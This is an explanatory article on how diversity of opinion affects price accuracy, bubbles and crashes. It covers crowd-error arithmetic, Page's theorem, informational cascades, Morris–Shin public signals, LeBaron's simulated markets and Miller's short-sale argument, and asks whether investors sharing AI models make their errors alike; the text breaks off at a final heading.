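# Diversity of opinion, asset bubbles and crashes, and what happens when investors read the news through the same AI

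## What is diversity of opinion, and why should it make prices more accurate?

Diversity of opinion, in finance, is the degree to which investors judge the same asset differently. An old idea about crowds suggests why it should make prices more accurate. When many people estimate the same quantity and make different mistakes, most of the mistakes cancel out, and the average estimate lands close to the truth. A stock market combines many investors' estimates into one price, so the price should be accurate as long as investors err in different directions. It can go badly wrong once their errors become alike, because those errors no longer cancel out.

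AI may make investors' errors more alike. Many investors now ask a language model (an AI system trained on text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) what a piece of news means for a stock. If one model, or several that give similar answers, interprets the news for much of the market, many investors may make the same mistakes. David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, made this argument to the trade magazine Institutional Investor in 2026. Trainer said AI is "undermining what we need for wisdom of the crowds to really work", and that when investors' views stop being independent, "that's what causes manias and bubbles". Trainer has a commercial stake in this, since New Constructs sells its own machine-learning research on company accounts and Trainer founded it partly to counter groupthink. The idea that varied errors cancel out and shared ones don't is mostly arithmetic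 and is much older than language models, but evidence is needed to tell whether AI has the effect Trainer describes.

### Prices, values, bubbles and crashes

The price of a share is whatever a buyer and a seller last agreed on. Its fundamental value is what the share is worth given the income it will pay. Suppose a share will pay 5 dollars next year. An investor who wants a return of 5 percent a year and expects the payment to stay the same forever should be willing to pay up to 100 dollars for it. One who wants the same return but expects the payment to grow by 1 percent a year should be willing to pay up to 125 dollars (5 dollars divided by 4 percent), and one who expects it to shrink by 1 percent a year should be willing to pay up to about 83. Nobody knows which of them is right, so small differences of opinion about the distant future can put honest estimates more than 40 dollars apart.

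A bubble is a long period in which an asset's price stays well above its fundamental value. A crash is a large, fast fall in price, often without news big enough to explain it. Investors who think a price is too high can sell any shares they own. Those who own none can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. They profit if the price has dropped by then. Without short selling, many pessimists' opinions would not be reflected in the price.

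These definitions are hard to apply because nobody can look up a fundamental value. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Markets*, a research note for the investment bank Morgan Stanley, contrast shares with bets on an election. The election result settles who was right, but nothing settles what a share was worth unless the company goes bankrupt or another firm buys it. They cite one attempt to check prices after the fact, which covered 13,800 US companies that began trading between 1975 and 2019. Academics divided the present value of what each company went on to earn by the price at which it first listed. The average ratio was 0.9, so prices were roughly right overall. But the median was only 0.2, meaning that half the companies earned a fifth of their first price or less. Mauboussin and Callahan read the median as a sign of inefficiency. It could equally come from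 correct prices if a few companies earn most of the money, just as most fairly priced lottery tickets pay nothing.

### Two meanings of diversity

"Diversity of opinion" can mean two things, and the difference matters for AI. One is disagreement, or how widely investors' estimates are spread at a given moment. The other is independence of errors, which means that knowing one investor has guessed too high doesn't help you predict whether another has.

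Suppose the true value of a share is 100 dollars, and four investors estimate it at 70, 90, 110 and 150. Their estimates vary widely, but the average is 105, which is close to the true value. Now suppose all four read the same overoptimistic report and each adds 20 dollars. They disagree exactly as much as before, but their average is now 125. Four other investors estimate 99, 100, 100 and 101, so they hardly disagree and their average is exactly right. Investors can therefore disagree widely and still share an error, and they may agree closely because the value is easy to estimate.

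Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, has a theorem that ties these cases together. It is known as the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the crowd = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

The squared error of the crowd is the gap between the average guess and the truth, multiplied by itself. The variance measures disagreement and is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Here are the three crowds from above and a fourth.

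| Guesses (truth = 100) | Average guess | Average squared error of members | Variance of guesses | Squared error of crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 90, 110, 150 | 105 | 900 | 875 | 25 |
| 90, 110, 130, 170 | 125 | 1,500 | 875 | 625 |
| 99, 100, 100, 101 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70, 90, 110, 210 | 120 | 3,300 | 2,900 | 400 |

The theorem is an identity, so it holds for any list of numbers. Since a variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its members. Mauboussin and Callahan add that you can make a crowd smarter either by reducing individual error or by increasing diversity, but extra diversity helps only if individual error rises by less than diversity does. In the last row, one investor has moved from 150 to 210, and the crowd does much worse even though the variance more than triples. The blog post *Crowds* (2015) describes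 a similar result in a classroom, where a teacher tried the exercise with a jar of M&Ms and the class average was far off, mostly because of a single outlier.

The standard success story is the ox that the Victorian scientist Francis Galton wrote about in 1907. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth had paid sixpence each to guess its dressed weight, and Galton collected 787 legible tickets. Mauboussin and Callahan ran the full set through Page's theorem. The average squared error of the guessers was 5,408.2, the variance of their guesses was 5,408.1, and the difference, 0.1, is the squared error of the crowd. The average guess came to 1,197 pounds, and so did the ox. (Many retellings have 1,198, a slip of Galton's own.)

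### What a small shared error does to an average

Page's theorem describes a single set of guesses once the true value is known. To predict how accurate a crowd will be in general, we need a formula for the typical error of its average guess.

Let there be N investors. Each one's error averages out to zero over many occasions and has a typical size of s dollars (its standard deviation). Let ρ, the error correlation, say how far any two investors' errors move together, with 0 for not at all and 1 for perfectly. The error of the average opinion is the sum of all the errors divided by N. The variance of that sum contains N terms of size s², one for each investor, and N(N − 1) terms of size ρs², one for each ordered pair of investors. Dividing by N² gives

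variance of the average error = s² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The part with N in it shrinks as the crowd grows. The bare ρ does not shrink, however many investors join.

Suppose 10,000 investors estimate the value of an asset worth 100 dollars, and each is typically off by 20 dollars. The table shows how the accuracy of their average estimate changes as their errors become more correlated. The last column shows how far individual estimates typically are from that average, which is all an outsider would notice by comparing them.

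| Error correlation ρ | Typical error of the average opinion | Independent investors who would do as well | Visible spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.20 | 10,000 | $20.0 |
| 0.01 | $2.01 | 99 | $19.9 |
| 0.1 | $6.33 | 10 | $19.0 |
| 0.5 | $14.14 | 2 | $14.1 |

If ten thousand investors are each typically off by 20 dollars and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 20 cents. A weak correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises that about thirtyfold, to more than 6 dollars, which makes the average about as accurate as that of ten independent investors. The spread of opinions narrows by only about a dollar, so anyone watching it would conclude that investors disagreed as much as ever.

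Mauboussin and Callahan quote a rule from the finance professor Jack Treynor for the special case in which investors' errors are wholly independent. The error in the price then falls roughly with the square root of the number of investors. Mauboussin and Callahan tested the effect of crowd size on Galton's tickets by drawing 50 at random, taking the average, and repeating this 25 times. The averages ranged over 37 pounds, compared with 57 pounds when they drew only 25 tickets at a time. There is also some evidence from betting with real money. The Queen's Club tennis tournament takes place every year and clashes with a major soccer tournament every second year. Brown and Yang, in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, found that tennis betting prices became significantly less informative when the clash drew bettors away. This supports the part of the formula that depends on N, the number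 of investors, but has no direct bearing on ρ.

The formula also shows how an AI adviser could help each investor and still make the price less accurate. In a large market, the typical error of the average estimate is very nearly s times the square root of ρ. Suppose everyone starts using a model that cuts s, their own typical error, from 20 dollars to 10. If the error correlation ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 at the same time, the two changes cancel out and the price is no more accurate than before. If ρ rises further, the price becomes less accurate, even though every investor is better informed. Much of the disagreement about AI and markets is about whether the fall in s outweighs the rise in ρ.

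The argument so far treats the price as a simple average of investors' opinions, which real prices match only loosely. A fund with a billion dollars moves the price more than a saver with a thousand. Pessimists who can't sell short may drop out of the market, and a rival theory concludes from this that disagreement itself raises prices. Investors also revise their estimates when they see the price, so the price affects the opinions it is supposed to average.

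### Treynor's bean jar

Treynor published the best-known classroom test of the idea in 1987. He asked 56 students to write down how many beans were in a jar. The jar held 850, the average guess was 871, and only one student came closer than the average, according to the economist Gary Smith in Mind Matters' *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2020). Other classes have had similar results. Michael Mauboussin's class in 2007 averaged 1,151 for a jar of 1,116, according to Morningstar's *The Wisdom of Crowds and the Fallibility of Markets*. In the classes that Mauboussin and Callahan describe at Columbia Business School, the average guess is consistently within 5 percent of the true number, although individual guesses are off by about 40 percent.

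After recording the students' first guesses, Treynor advised them to allow for the air space at the top of the jar and to remember that a plastic jar has thinner walls than a glass one. In the second round, which gets less attention than the first, the average guess rose to 979.2, or 15 percent too high and about six times as far off as before. Treynor wrote that the cautions "weren't intended to be misleading" but seemed to have introduced some shared error into the estimates.

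Air space at the top means fewer beans and thinner walls mean more, so the two hints should have pulled the guesses in opposite directions. Neither hint was false, but the students seem to have overreacted to them in the same way, which was enough to make their average guess less accurate. One class guessing twice is thin evidence, and people asked to guess again might drift for reasons unrelated to the hints. Still, Treynor compared the hints to published research on a stock, which reaches many investors at once. An AI model that explains the news to millions of people would be an even closer match, and by this reasoning its explanations could be sensible and still make prices less accurate.

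The fund manager Joel Greenblatt got an even larger effect by letting students hear one another's guesses, whereas Treynor's students had all heard the same outside source. Greenblatt asked a class of ninth-graders to write down how many jelly beans they thought were in a jar, and the average guess was off by 5. He then had them answer aloud, one after another, with the option of changing their guesses, and the average fell to about half the true number. Greenblatt thought the stock market resembles the spoken round, since investors all know what is in the newspaper and what their neighbors are saying.

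### What a crowd needs in order to be wise

The journalist James Surowiecki popularized the subject in his 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, which argues that crowds do well only under certain conditions. These are diversity of opinion, independence, decentralization (people can draw on their own local knowledge) and some way of turning private judgments into a collective one. The arithmetic supports treating diversity and independence as separate conditions. Mauboussin and Callahan shorten the list to diversity, aggregation and incentives, and count independence as part of diversity.

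Diversity here means differences in people's information, background knowledge, rules of thumb and the categories they use. For example, an analyst who sorts companies by industry puts Nordstrom with Dollar General because both are retailers, while one who sorts by brand puts it with Ferrari because both are premium names. Given the same news about luxury spending, the two will reach different conclusions about Nordstrom. Two investors who ask the same AI model may well get the same categories, and then they lose a difference that used to make their errors differ, even if they started with different facts.

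An exchange aggregates opinions by matching buyers' and sellers' orders, which produces a price. This mechanism achieves a surprising amount by itself. In one line of laboratory work, simulated traders with a budget limit but no intelligence achieved allocative efficiency similar to that of human traders, meaning that they did a similar job of getting goods to the people who value them most. But that is easier than estimating what an uncertain stream of future income is worth.

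Incentives reward people for being right and penalize them for being wrong, but they also affect diversity, because a market pays best for being right when others are wrong. *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) studies this with a computer model. Simulated forecasters predict whether an outcome will be good or bad by looking at a few of the many attributes that determine it, and the majority prediction counts as the crowd's. Forecasters who look at the same attributes make the same predictions. In some runs, each forecaster earns a fixed reward for a correct answer. In others, the correct forecasters split a pot, so a correct answer pays far more when few others give it. The runs also vary in whether forecasters learn alone or can copy more successful ones.

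Crowds were most accurate when the pot was split and people learned on their own, although individuals were least accurate in that setting. Copying made the crowd less accurate. The model has votes instead of prices, so nothing like a bubble can form in it, but it shows that a group can end up worse off when people sensibly adopt the best method they can see.

Mauboussin and Callahan think diversity is the condition most likely to fail in financial markets, because investing is social. They call it a diversity breakdown when investors share the same beliefs. This can happen when everyone adopts the same view, which they consider unlikely, or when people with a different view can't or won't trade.

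The economist John Kay objected in the *Financial Times* in 2014 that regulators had come to design markets around Galton's ox. He wrote that the belief that many casual opinions value a company better than informed investors who engage closely with it is "an article of faith rather than a matter of empirical evidence". His objection goes too far for questions that are eventually settled. Mauboussin and Callahan show data from more than 72 million trades on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, where contracts won about as often as their prices implied, apart from a slight tendency to overprice long shots. But Kay has a point about shares, because a company's value can't be checked the way beans can be counted or an ox weighed, and crowds' success at those tasks doesn't prove that they can value companies.

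### How to tell whether diversity is falling

Researchers have several ways to measure diversity, and each can mistake something else for it.

The simplest measure is the spread of forecasts, such as the standard deviation of analysts' predictions of a company's earnings. This measures disagreement but not independence. In the example with ten thousand investors, the spread narrowed by 5 percent while the typical error of the average rose from 20 cents to more than 6 dollars. The spread also widens when a business becomes harder to predict, even if analysts are thinking no more independently than before. Analysts also don't set the price. Mauboussin and Callahan point to research showing that widely dispersed analyst views don't produce an accurate price if the pessimists can't act on their views.

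Another way to measure disagreement is to take trading volume and subtract what news and price changes would normally explain. Every trade needs a buyer and a seller, who presumably see things differently, so unexplained trading suggests disagreement. But people also sell shares to buy a house, and funds trade to get back to their target weights, so a rise in volume may not mean more disagreement.

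The correlation of errors is the measure closest to what the theory describes, but calculating it requires knowing the truth. That is possible for earnings forecasts and elections, though mostly not for the value of a share, so researchers use the correlation of returns or trades instead. Two investors' portfolios may rise and fall together because the investors hold the same opinions, or because a change in interest rates altered the real value of everything they own.

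Mauboussin and Callahan admit that a breakdown in diversity is difficult to measure. They suggest watching for common holdings, strong sentiment, large price moves and extreme valuations. These may be useful warning signs for investors, but using extreme valuations to test the theory is circular, because a loss of diversity is supposed to explain them. A computer simulation avoids this problem. In the artificial stock market built by the economist Blake LeBaron, the researcher can read every trader's rule and count how many different ones remain in use before a crash.

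## How do investors' opinions become alike, and how does that lead to a crash?

Investors can end up making the same trades because they copy one another, rely on the same information, or follow the same trading rule. Outsiders would struggle to tell these apart, since many people buy at once in every case. Only copying counts as herding in the strict sense, which means buying because others have bought and against one's own information. Two investors who buy after reading the same report aren't herding, though their mistakes may match just as closely. The distinction matters because a price that moves with every trade discourages copying but does much less to stop people from relying on the same report or rule.

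### Copying other investors

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the standard model of copying. People make a yes-or-no choice one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. For example, suppose a stake in a project costs 50 dollars and will pay either 100 dollars or nothing, with even odds. Each investor gets a private hint that is right two times in three, and the hints err independently. An investor who is indifferent between buying and declining flips a coin.

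The first investor buys if the hint is good and declines if it is bad, so everyone can work out what the hint was. Suppose the first investor bought. The second also buys if the second hint is good. If it is bad, the two hints cancel out and the coin decides. Now suppose the second investor bought too, and the third gets a bad hint. The first purchase came from a good hint, and the second probably did, though the coin may have decided it. The chance that the project pays is therefore 5 in 9, so the third investor buys despite the bad hint. Because the third would have bought with either hint, the fourth learns nothing from that purchase, is in the same position, and buys too. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, in which private information no longer affects what anyone does.

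Suppose the project is good. The first two investors both buy 5 times in 9, which starts a cascade of buying, and both decline 2 times in 9, which starts a cascade of declining. The other 2 times in 9 they split, and the third investor is in the same position as the first. This repeats until a cascade begins, so buying and declining cascades occur in the ratio 5 to 2, and the crowd wrongly declines 2 times in 7. After ten investors, the chance that no cascade has begun is only about 1 in 1,800.

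So a crowd of any size is right about 71 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a single investor following a single hint. If 101 investors had voted according to their hints, the majority would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The crowd has enough information to be almost certain but uses almost none of it, because once a cascade begins, the investors' decisions are all right or all wrong together, even though their hints err independently.

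A cascade rests on very little information, so it is easy to break. In this example, a single public report that contradicts the crowd makes the next investor's own hint matter again, even if the report is no more reliable than one private hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues think this explains why fads, booms and crashes can reverse suddenly. They also consider a case where people can see one another's hints, not just their choices. Contrary hints then accumulate in public, and a long enough run of them reverses the crowd's choice.

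### Why a moving price gets in the way

The stake in the project costs 50 dollars no matter how many people have already bought it. But share prices rise when people buy, and Avery and Zemsky (1998) showed in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that this prevents herding if traders have private information only about how some event affects the share's value.

To see why, suppose the hints are about a share that will turn out to be worth 100 dollars or nothing, and a dealer keeps the price equal to its expected value given the trades so far. (A real dealer would add a margin.)

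| Purchases so far | Price | Value to someone with a good hint | Value to someone with a bad hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $67 | $33 |
| 1 | $67 | $80 | $50 |
| 2 | $80 | $89 | $67 |
| 3 | $89 | $94 | $80 |

The price always lies between what an investor with a good hint and an investor with a bad hint think the share is worth. After two purchases, an investor with a bad hint values the share at 67 dollars and sells because the price is 80, whereas the same person would have bought the 50-dollar stake. Every trade therefore reveals the trader's hint, and the price gets closer to the share's true value as more people trade.

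Herding comes back when traders are unsure both whether anything has happened to the company and, if so, whether it was good or bad. Suppose a share is worth 50 dollars if nothing has happened, and either 100 dollars or 0 dollars if something has. Investors know when something has happened and get the usual hints about whether it was good or bad. The dealer puts the chance that anything has happened at 10 percent, and expects orders to arrive at random if nothing has. Two purchases in a row could easily be chance, so the dealer raises the price only to about 53 dollars. An investor who knows that something has happened treats the same purchases as two good hints. Even with a bad hint of their own, that investor values the share at 67 dollars, and so buys.

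This is herding in the strict sense, but it does little damage. The dealer knows that informed investors would now buy regardless of their hints, and so treats further purchases only as evidence that something has happened. After four more purchases the price reaches 70 dollars, and the next investor with a bad hint sells. While the herd lasts, the price never exceeds 80 dollars, which is what the two genuine hints justify. Avery and Zemsky find more generally that herding need not distort prices, because the market gives less weight to trades made during a herd.

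Serious mispricing requires a third kind of uncertainty, about how good the traders' information is. If the dealer can't tell well-informed buyers from poorly informed ones who are copying, the dealer mistakes a run of copied purchases for independent discoveries, and the price climbs too far. In effect, the dealer has underestimated how correlated the buyers' errors are. Avery and Zemsky found that this mispricing can be significant but is short-lived, so it is a more likely explanation for a spike than for a bubble that lasts years.

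Simple cascades are therefore a weak explanation for overpricing in a busy stock market. They fit better where the price is fixed, as in an initial public offering, where a company first sells its shares to the public at a price it sets in advance. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Welch on that case. They also cite Scharfstein and Stein, in whose model a manager imitates an earlier manager to look capable. A moving price doesn't remove that motive, because a manager who copies at a fair price expects to lose nothing and protects their reputation.

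### Relying on the same information

Investors can make the same mistake without watching one another. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) describes a model in which people want their actions both to fit the facts and to be close to what others do. Investors who plan to sell soon have both motives, because the price they get will depend on what other people think of the share by then. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes described this kind of investor as trying to "guess better than the crowd how the crowd will behave", in a passage that Brock and Hommes quote in *Rational Animal Spirits*.

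Each person sees a public signal, which is the same for everyone, and a private one. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β the precision of the private one, where precision means one divided by the variance of the signal's error. Let r, between 0 and 1, measure how much people care about matching others. Everyone then chooses

action = (1 − r) × own estimate of the truth + r × own estimate of the average action

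The public signal is useful for guessing the truth, and even more useful for guessing what other people will do, because they have all seen it too. Suppose everybody gives it a weight of w. Other people's private signals average out to the truth, so my best guess of the average action is w times the public signal plus (1 − w) times my own estimate of the truth. Putting that into the formula and solving for the w that reproduces itself gives

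weight on the public signal = α / [α + β(1 − r)]

If the two signals are equally precise, someone who cares only about the truth weights them equally. At r = 0.5, the public signal gets two thirds of the weight. The table also shows how this affects accuracy in a very large crowd, assuming each signal is typically off by 20 dollars and using the crowd's average action as a stand-in for the price.

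| Wish to match others (r) | Weight on public signal | Error correlation | Typical error of one investor | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $14.1 | $10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | $14.9 | $13.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.96 | $17.0 | $16.7 |

If investors had only private signals, the average of their estimates would be almost exactly right. Adding a public signal makes each investor's estimate more accurate but makes the average much less accurate. The average gets even worse when investors also want to match one another.

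Economists have argued over whether this is a reason to publish less. Morris and Shin showed that more public information always helps people who have no useful private information, but can hurt people who do. Svensson, in *The Social Value of Public Information*, replied that it hurts only in very special circumstances. The algebra supports him, since extra public information does harm only if each person's private information is more than eight times as precise as the public signal. This argument is about how close individuals get to the truth, and on that measure the table also supports Svensson, since even at r = 0.8 an investor does better with the public signal than without it. But the price depends on investors' average opinion, which the public signal makes less accurate in every row.

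The problem also turns up when some people are better connected than others. Murayama (2025) finds that in networks with a well-connected core, someone at the edge may keep a signal private so that the core doesn't overreact to it. That can do harm too, since the core then lacks information it could have used.

Allen, Morris and Shin applied the idea to asset prices in 2006, in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*. Their traders hold an asset briefly and then sell it to the next group, so today's price depends on what today's traders expect the next ones to think. Suppose a share is really worth 100 dollars, a public report puts it at 120, and private signals, which are as precise as the report, average out to 100. Traders' average estimate of its value is then 110. Traders who have to sell tomorrow must instead predict the next group's average estimate, which will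 be halfway between the report and the true value. Since they estimate the true value at 110 on average, their average prediction is 115. If the share has to change hands once more, the figure is 117.50. The more often a share will change hands before it pays out, the closer its price gets to the public report. In the full model traders also learn something from the price, but public information still gets too much weight. This leads to overpricing only when the report is too optimistic, and a report that is too pessimistic would hold the price down.

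### Following the same rule

A trading rule turns information into orders, such as buying whatever has gone up over the past six months. People who use the same rule buy and sell at the same times, even if they have never heard of one another. Institutions did this in 1987 with portfolio insurance (a scheme for selling as prices fall), and computer-driven hedge funds did it in 2007, when they lost money simultaneously.

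Investors can settle on the same rule because it has been making money. In Brock and Hommes's model, traders choose between valuing companies and following trends according to what each has earned. A number called the intensity of choice sets how strongly traders respond to a difference in profit. If trend following has earned one unit more, about 73 percent of traders follow trends at an intensity of 1, and more than 99 percent do at an intensity of 5. When valuing companies costs more than following trends, a high enough intensity keeps the price from settling. The price then moves irregularly between periods near fundamental value and self-fulfilling trends up or down.

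LeBaron's artificial stock markets are more detailed. *Agent-based Financial Markets* (LeBaron, 2004), an overview of them, attributes crashes to "some type of strategy correlation" that keeps the law of large numbers, the tendency of independent errors to cancel, from working well. *Heterogeneous Gain Learning and the Dynamics of Asset Prices* (LeBaron, 2012) describes a version simple enough to analyze, in which 16,000 simulated traders divide their savings between cash and a single stock. The stock's dividends grow by about 2 percent a year and vary about as much as American dividends have, so the dividends themselves give little cause for a crash.

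The traders choose among 4,000 forecasting rules. Some rules follow trends, some compare the price with dividends, some look for patterns in the last three weeks' returns, and a buy-and-hold rule assumes that the future will look like the long-run average. Rules also differ in memory, with the weight on past data halving every year at one extreme and every 50 years at the other. From time to time, a randomly chosen trader compares their current rule with another picked at random, and switches if the other has done better. Traders whose rules earn well also grow richer. LeBaron ran the model for 200,000 weeks, or almost 4,000 years, and got slow climbs in price far above fundamental value, followed by sudden falls below it.

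A crash in such a market starts with a rising price. The rules that hold a lot of stock have earned the most, so traders and money move toward them. Trend followers load up on stock. Traders who compare prices with dividends should be selling by now, but those with short memories are working from data in which high prices haven't been followed by falls, so they no longer forecast one.

Falling estimates of risk push in the same direction. LeBaron's traders follow a textbook formula for how much of their savings to put in the stock:

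share in stock = (expected return + σ²/2) / (3.5 × σ²)

Here σ is the trader's estimate of how much the stock's return varies. If a trader expects a return of 5 percent a year and σ is 20 percent, the formula gives a share of one half. If steady prices have lowered σ to 15 percent, the share is 78 percent. At a σ of 13 percent, the share reaches the 95 percent ceiling that LeBaron imposes. The trader has then nearly doubled the bet without becoming more optimistic about returns.

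### Where the buyers go

Investors who want a fixed share of their savings in stock normally steady the market, because they have to buy when the price falls. Someone with $50,000 in stock and $50,000 in cash who wants to stay half invested has to buy $2,500 of stock after a 10 percent fall. Someone with $95,000 in stock and $5,000 in cash who wants to stay 95 percent invested has to buy only $475. An investor with $100,000 in savings who has borrowed to hold $150,000 in stock has to sell $7,500 to keep the same ratio of stock to savings.

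Suppose a thousand investors have 100,000 dollars each, and somebody else sells a million dollars' worth of shares in a company. If the thousand want to keep half their money in the company's shares, the price has to fall by about 4 percent before they will buy everything on offer. If they want to keep 95 percent in the shares, it has to fall by about 17 percent. The second fall is larger because the investors have less cash left to buy with, even though the sale is the same size and nobody has learned anything new about the company.

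Trend followers sell when the price drops, which pushes it down further. *A Real Minsky Moment in an Artificial Stock Market* (LeBaron, 2012) plots total demand in a simulated market at each possible price, in quiet times and during a crash. In quiet times a slightly lower price brings in enough buyers to stop a fall. During a crash demand barely responds to price over a wide range, so a small drop in demand makes the price fall a long way before enough buyers appear. Traders who go by dividends could in principle buy, but in this version of the model they hold only about a tenth of the wealth, while trend followers hold 40 to 45 percent. Some of the dividend traders also hold back after a crash because their estimates of risk have just jumped.

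LeBaron's own experiments complicate the idea that markets crash because traders crowd into one rule. When LeBaron stopped traders from switching rules, prices behaved much the same, so switching can't be essential. Money can still move from losing rules to winning ones, and *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020) describes a simulated market where such shifts in wealth among three strategies are enough to cause bursts of volatility and long periods of mispricing. In another run, every trader had a very long memory. These traders were more alike than those in any of LeBaron's other experiments, yet the price settled down without crashes.

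However, LeBaron had to make those long-memory traders more cautious than usual to get this result. At the normal level of caution, they judged the stock so safe that they held as much of it as the rules allowed, and the market could become unstable again. This suggests that sharing a rule is harmless until traders have all reached the same full position and have no cash left to buy with. In Brock and Hommes's model, a wider range of beliefs can itself make prices unstable, which fits even less well with the simple story that crashes happen when opinions become alike. Prices in their model can also become less stable when traders judge strategies on a longer record of profits, whereas in LeBaron's markets short memories cause the instability. Results like these depend a good deal on how the modeler sets up the competition between strategies.

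The 2012 version of LeBaron's simulation allows no borrowing or short selling, because either would require rules for bankruptcy and credit limits. Adding borrowing would probably make crashes worse, as it does for the investor with 150,000 dollars in stock. Adding short sellers might make bubbles smaller, and they could be some of the missing buyers in a crash, because they need to buy shares back. The simulation therefore can't show how much of a bubble would remain with short sellers in the market. It does show that a market can crash without borrowed money.

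LeBaron's simulated prices share several features with real ones, including violent weeks that cluster together and long swings around fundamental value. But other mechanisms might produce the same patterns. The simulated market is also more volatile than the real one, and its annual returns vary by 26 percent, compared with 17 percent for the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. In an earlier draft of the paper, LeBaron (2010) warns against reading the four families of rules as strategies that real traders use.

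### Why a crowded market looks calm before it breaks

In these simulations, trading volume drifts down as a bubble grows and often reaches a low just before the crash. The traders' average estimate of risk is also often lowest near the top. After the crash, volume jumps and stays high for up to 100 weeks. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that good times make investors overconfident until they take on positions they can't sustain, and LeBaron presents the simulation as a working version of that idea.

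Traders in LeBaron's simulation have good reason to expect a calm market to stay calm. Over the whole run, rules that estimate risk from recent data forecast it about 15 percent more accurately than a fixed long-run average does, because quiet weeks usually follow quiet weeks. Traders who use these rules do well most of the time, so competition doesn't drive them out. The estimates fail at the top of a bubble, when prices have been steady because most traders already hold what they want and few are selling.

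The simulation contains a warning sign. Normally a lower price makes traders want more stock, but before a crash it starts to make them want less. On average, this happens about three weeks ahead in one version of the model and five in the other, though LeBaron cautions that the exact timing may partly reflect how the crashes were dated. Investors in a real market couldn't use the signal, because it depends on what every trader would do at prices that haven't occurred.

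## Can disagreement inflate a bubble too?

Disagreement can protect a market because varied errors cancel out and some traders still buy when prices fall. But the economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that it can also push prices up. If investors can't easily bet against a share, the people who think most highly of it set its price, and the more opinions differ, the more those people will pay.

### When optimists set the price

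*Implications of Short Selling and Divergence of Opinion for Investment Strategy* (Miller, 2004) restates the argument using investors who each buy at most one share. Suppose a company has issued 25 shares, and 100 investors' valuations of a share are spread evenly between 80 and 120 dollars. At a price of 100 dollars, 50 investors want a share, so they bid the price up to 110, where only 25 buyers remain. If valuations run only from 95 to 105, the price stops at 102.50.

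The average opinion is 100 dollars in both cases. If the share is worth 100, investors are right on average, but the price is still too high because the 75 who don't own the share can't push the price down.

The size of the effect depends on how many investors it takes to hold all the shares. With evenly spaced valuations,

price = average opinion + h × (1 − 2q)

where h is half the width of the range of valuations and q is the fraction of investors needed.

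| Fraction of investors needed | Price if valuations run from 80 to 120 | Price if they run from 95 to 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $118 | $104.50 |
| 25% | $110 | $102.50 |
| 50% | $100 | $100 |
| 75% | $90 | $97.50 |

Disagreement raises a stock's price only if a minority of investors can hold all the shares. If a majority must hold them, disagreement lowers the price. Individual stocks are normally held by a small minority. Miller cites research showing that the average American stock was in the portfolios of only 1.29 percent of mutual funds, and that even among the largest fifth of companies the figure was about 7 percent.

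Short sellers reduce the effect by adding to the supply, since somebody has to own each borrowed share they sell. To bring the price in the example from 110 to 100 dollars, they would have to borrow and sell 25 shares, as many as the company has issued. In 1993, according to Miller, short sales for the median company on the main American exchanges were 0.82 percent of its shares, and even the most heavily shorted 1 percent of companies reached about 13 percent. Short sales of 13 percent would lower the price in the example by 1.30 dollars.

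Flynn (2003), in *Limited Arbitrage, Segmentation, and Investor Heterogeneity*, explains why pessimists don't sell more. Rules keep many funds from selling short. At the time, a small investor had to leave a broker collateral worth 150 percent of the borrowed shares and earned no interest on it. Hedge funds got better terms, but the interest they earned fell when many people wanted to borrow the same share, which is when betting against it looks most attractive. Short sellers also lose money if a mispricing grows before it shrinks. The oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell split their profits 60 to 40, yet the ratio of their market values strayed from that split by as much as 35 percent.

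Nothing comparable stops investors from buying a share that is too cheap, and a single rich investor can take over the whole company. Miller therefore expects overpriced shares to be much more common than underpriced ones.

The assumption that everyone buys one share or none makes the effect look stronger than it is. *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2004) presents a version in which investors buy more shares the cheaper they think the shares are, and want a discount for taking risk. Suppose valuations average 100 dollars and the discount is 5 dollars, so the price would be 95 dollars if everyone could sell short freely. Without short selling, valuations from 80 to 120 dollars raise the price to 100 dollars. Valuations from 95 to 105 dollars leave it at 95, because even the most pessimistic investor doesn't want to sell short at that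 price, so mild disagreement may not raise the price.

Evidence on Miller's theory is mixed. If optimists overpay for shares that investors disagree about, those shares should later earn low returns. Diether, Malloy and Scherbina found this in 2002, using the spread of analysts' earnings forecasts to measure disagreement. But Johnson (2004), in *Forecast Dispersion and the Cross Section of Expected Returns*, showed that the same pattern can arise without short-sale constraints. Shares in a company with debts work like an option, since shareholders keep the gains and can lose no more than their stake. Option theory implies that the expected return on such shares falls as uncertainty about that particular company rises, and a wide spread of forecasts may simply be a sign of that uncertainty. *Price of Analyst Disagreement* (2026) lists nine studies that find the opposite pattern, in which greater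 disagreement goes with higher returns.

Another test counts how many investors own a stock. CFA Institute's *Breadth of Ownership and Stock Returns (Digest Summary)* (2003) explains that when few investors own a stock, many pessimists are probably sitting out and the price is probably too high. Miller reports that stocks that had lost the most mutual-fund owners returned 6.38 percentage points less over the next year than stocks that had gained the most, or 4.95 points less after adjusting for other known influences on returns. This supports the theory, but Miller doubts that the theory explains the result. Large funds take months to build or sell a position, so a fund that has just sold out may only be the first of several sellers.

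### Paying for the chance to resell

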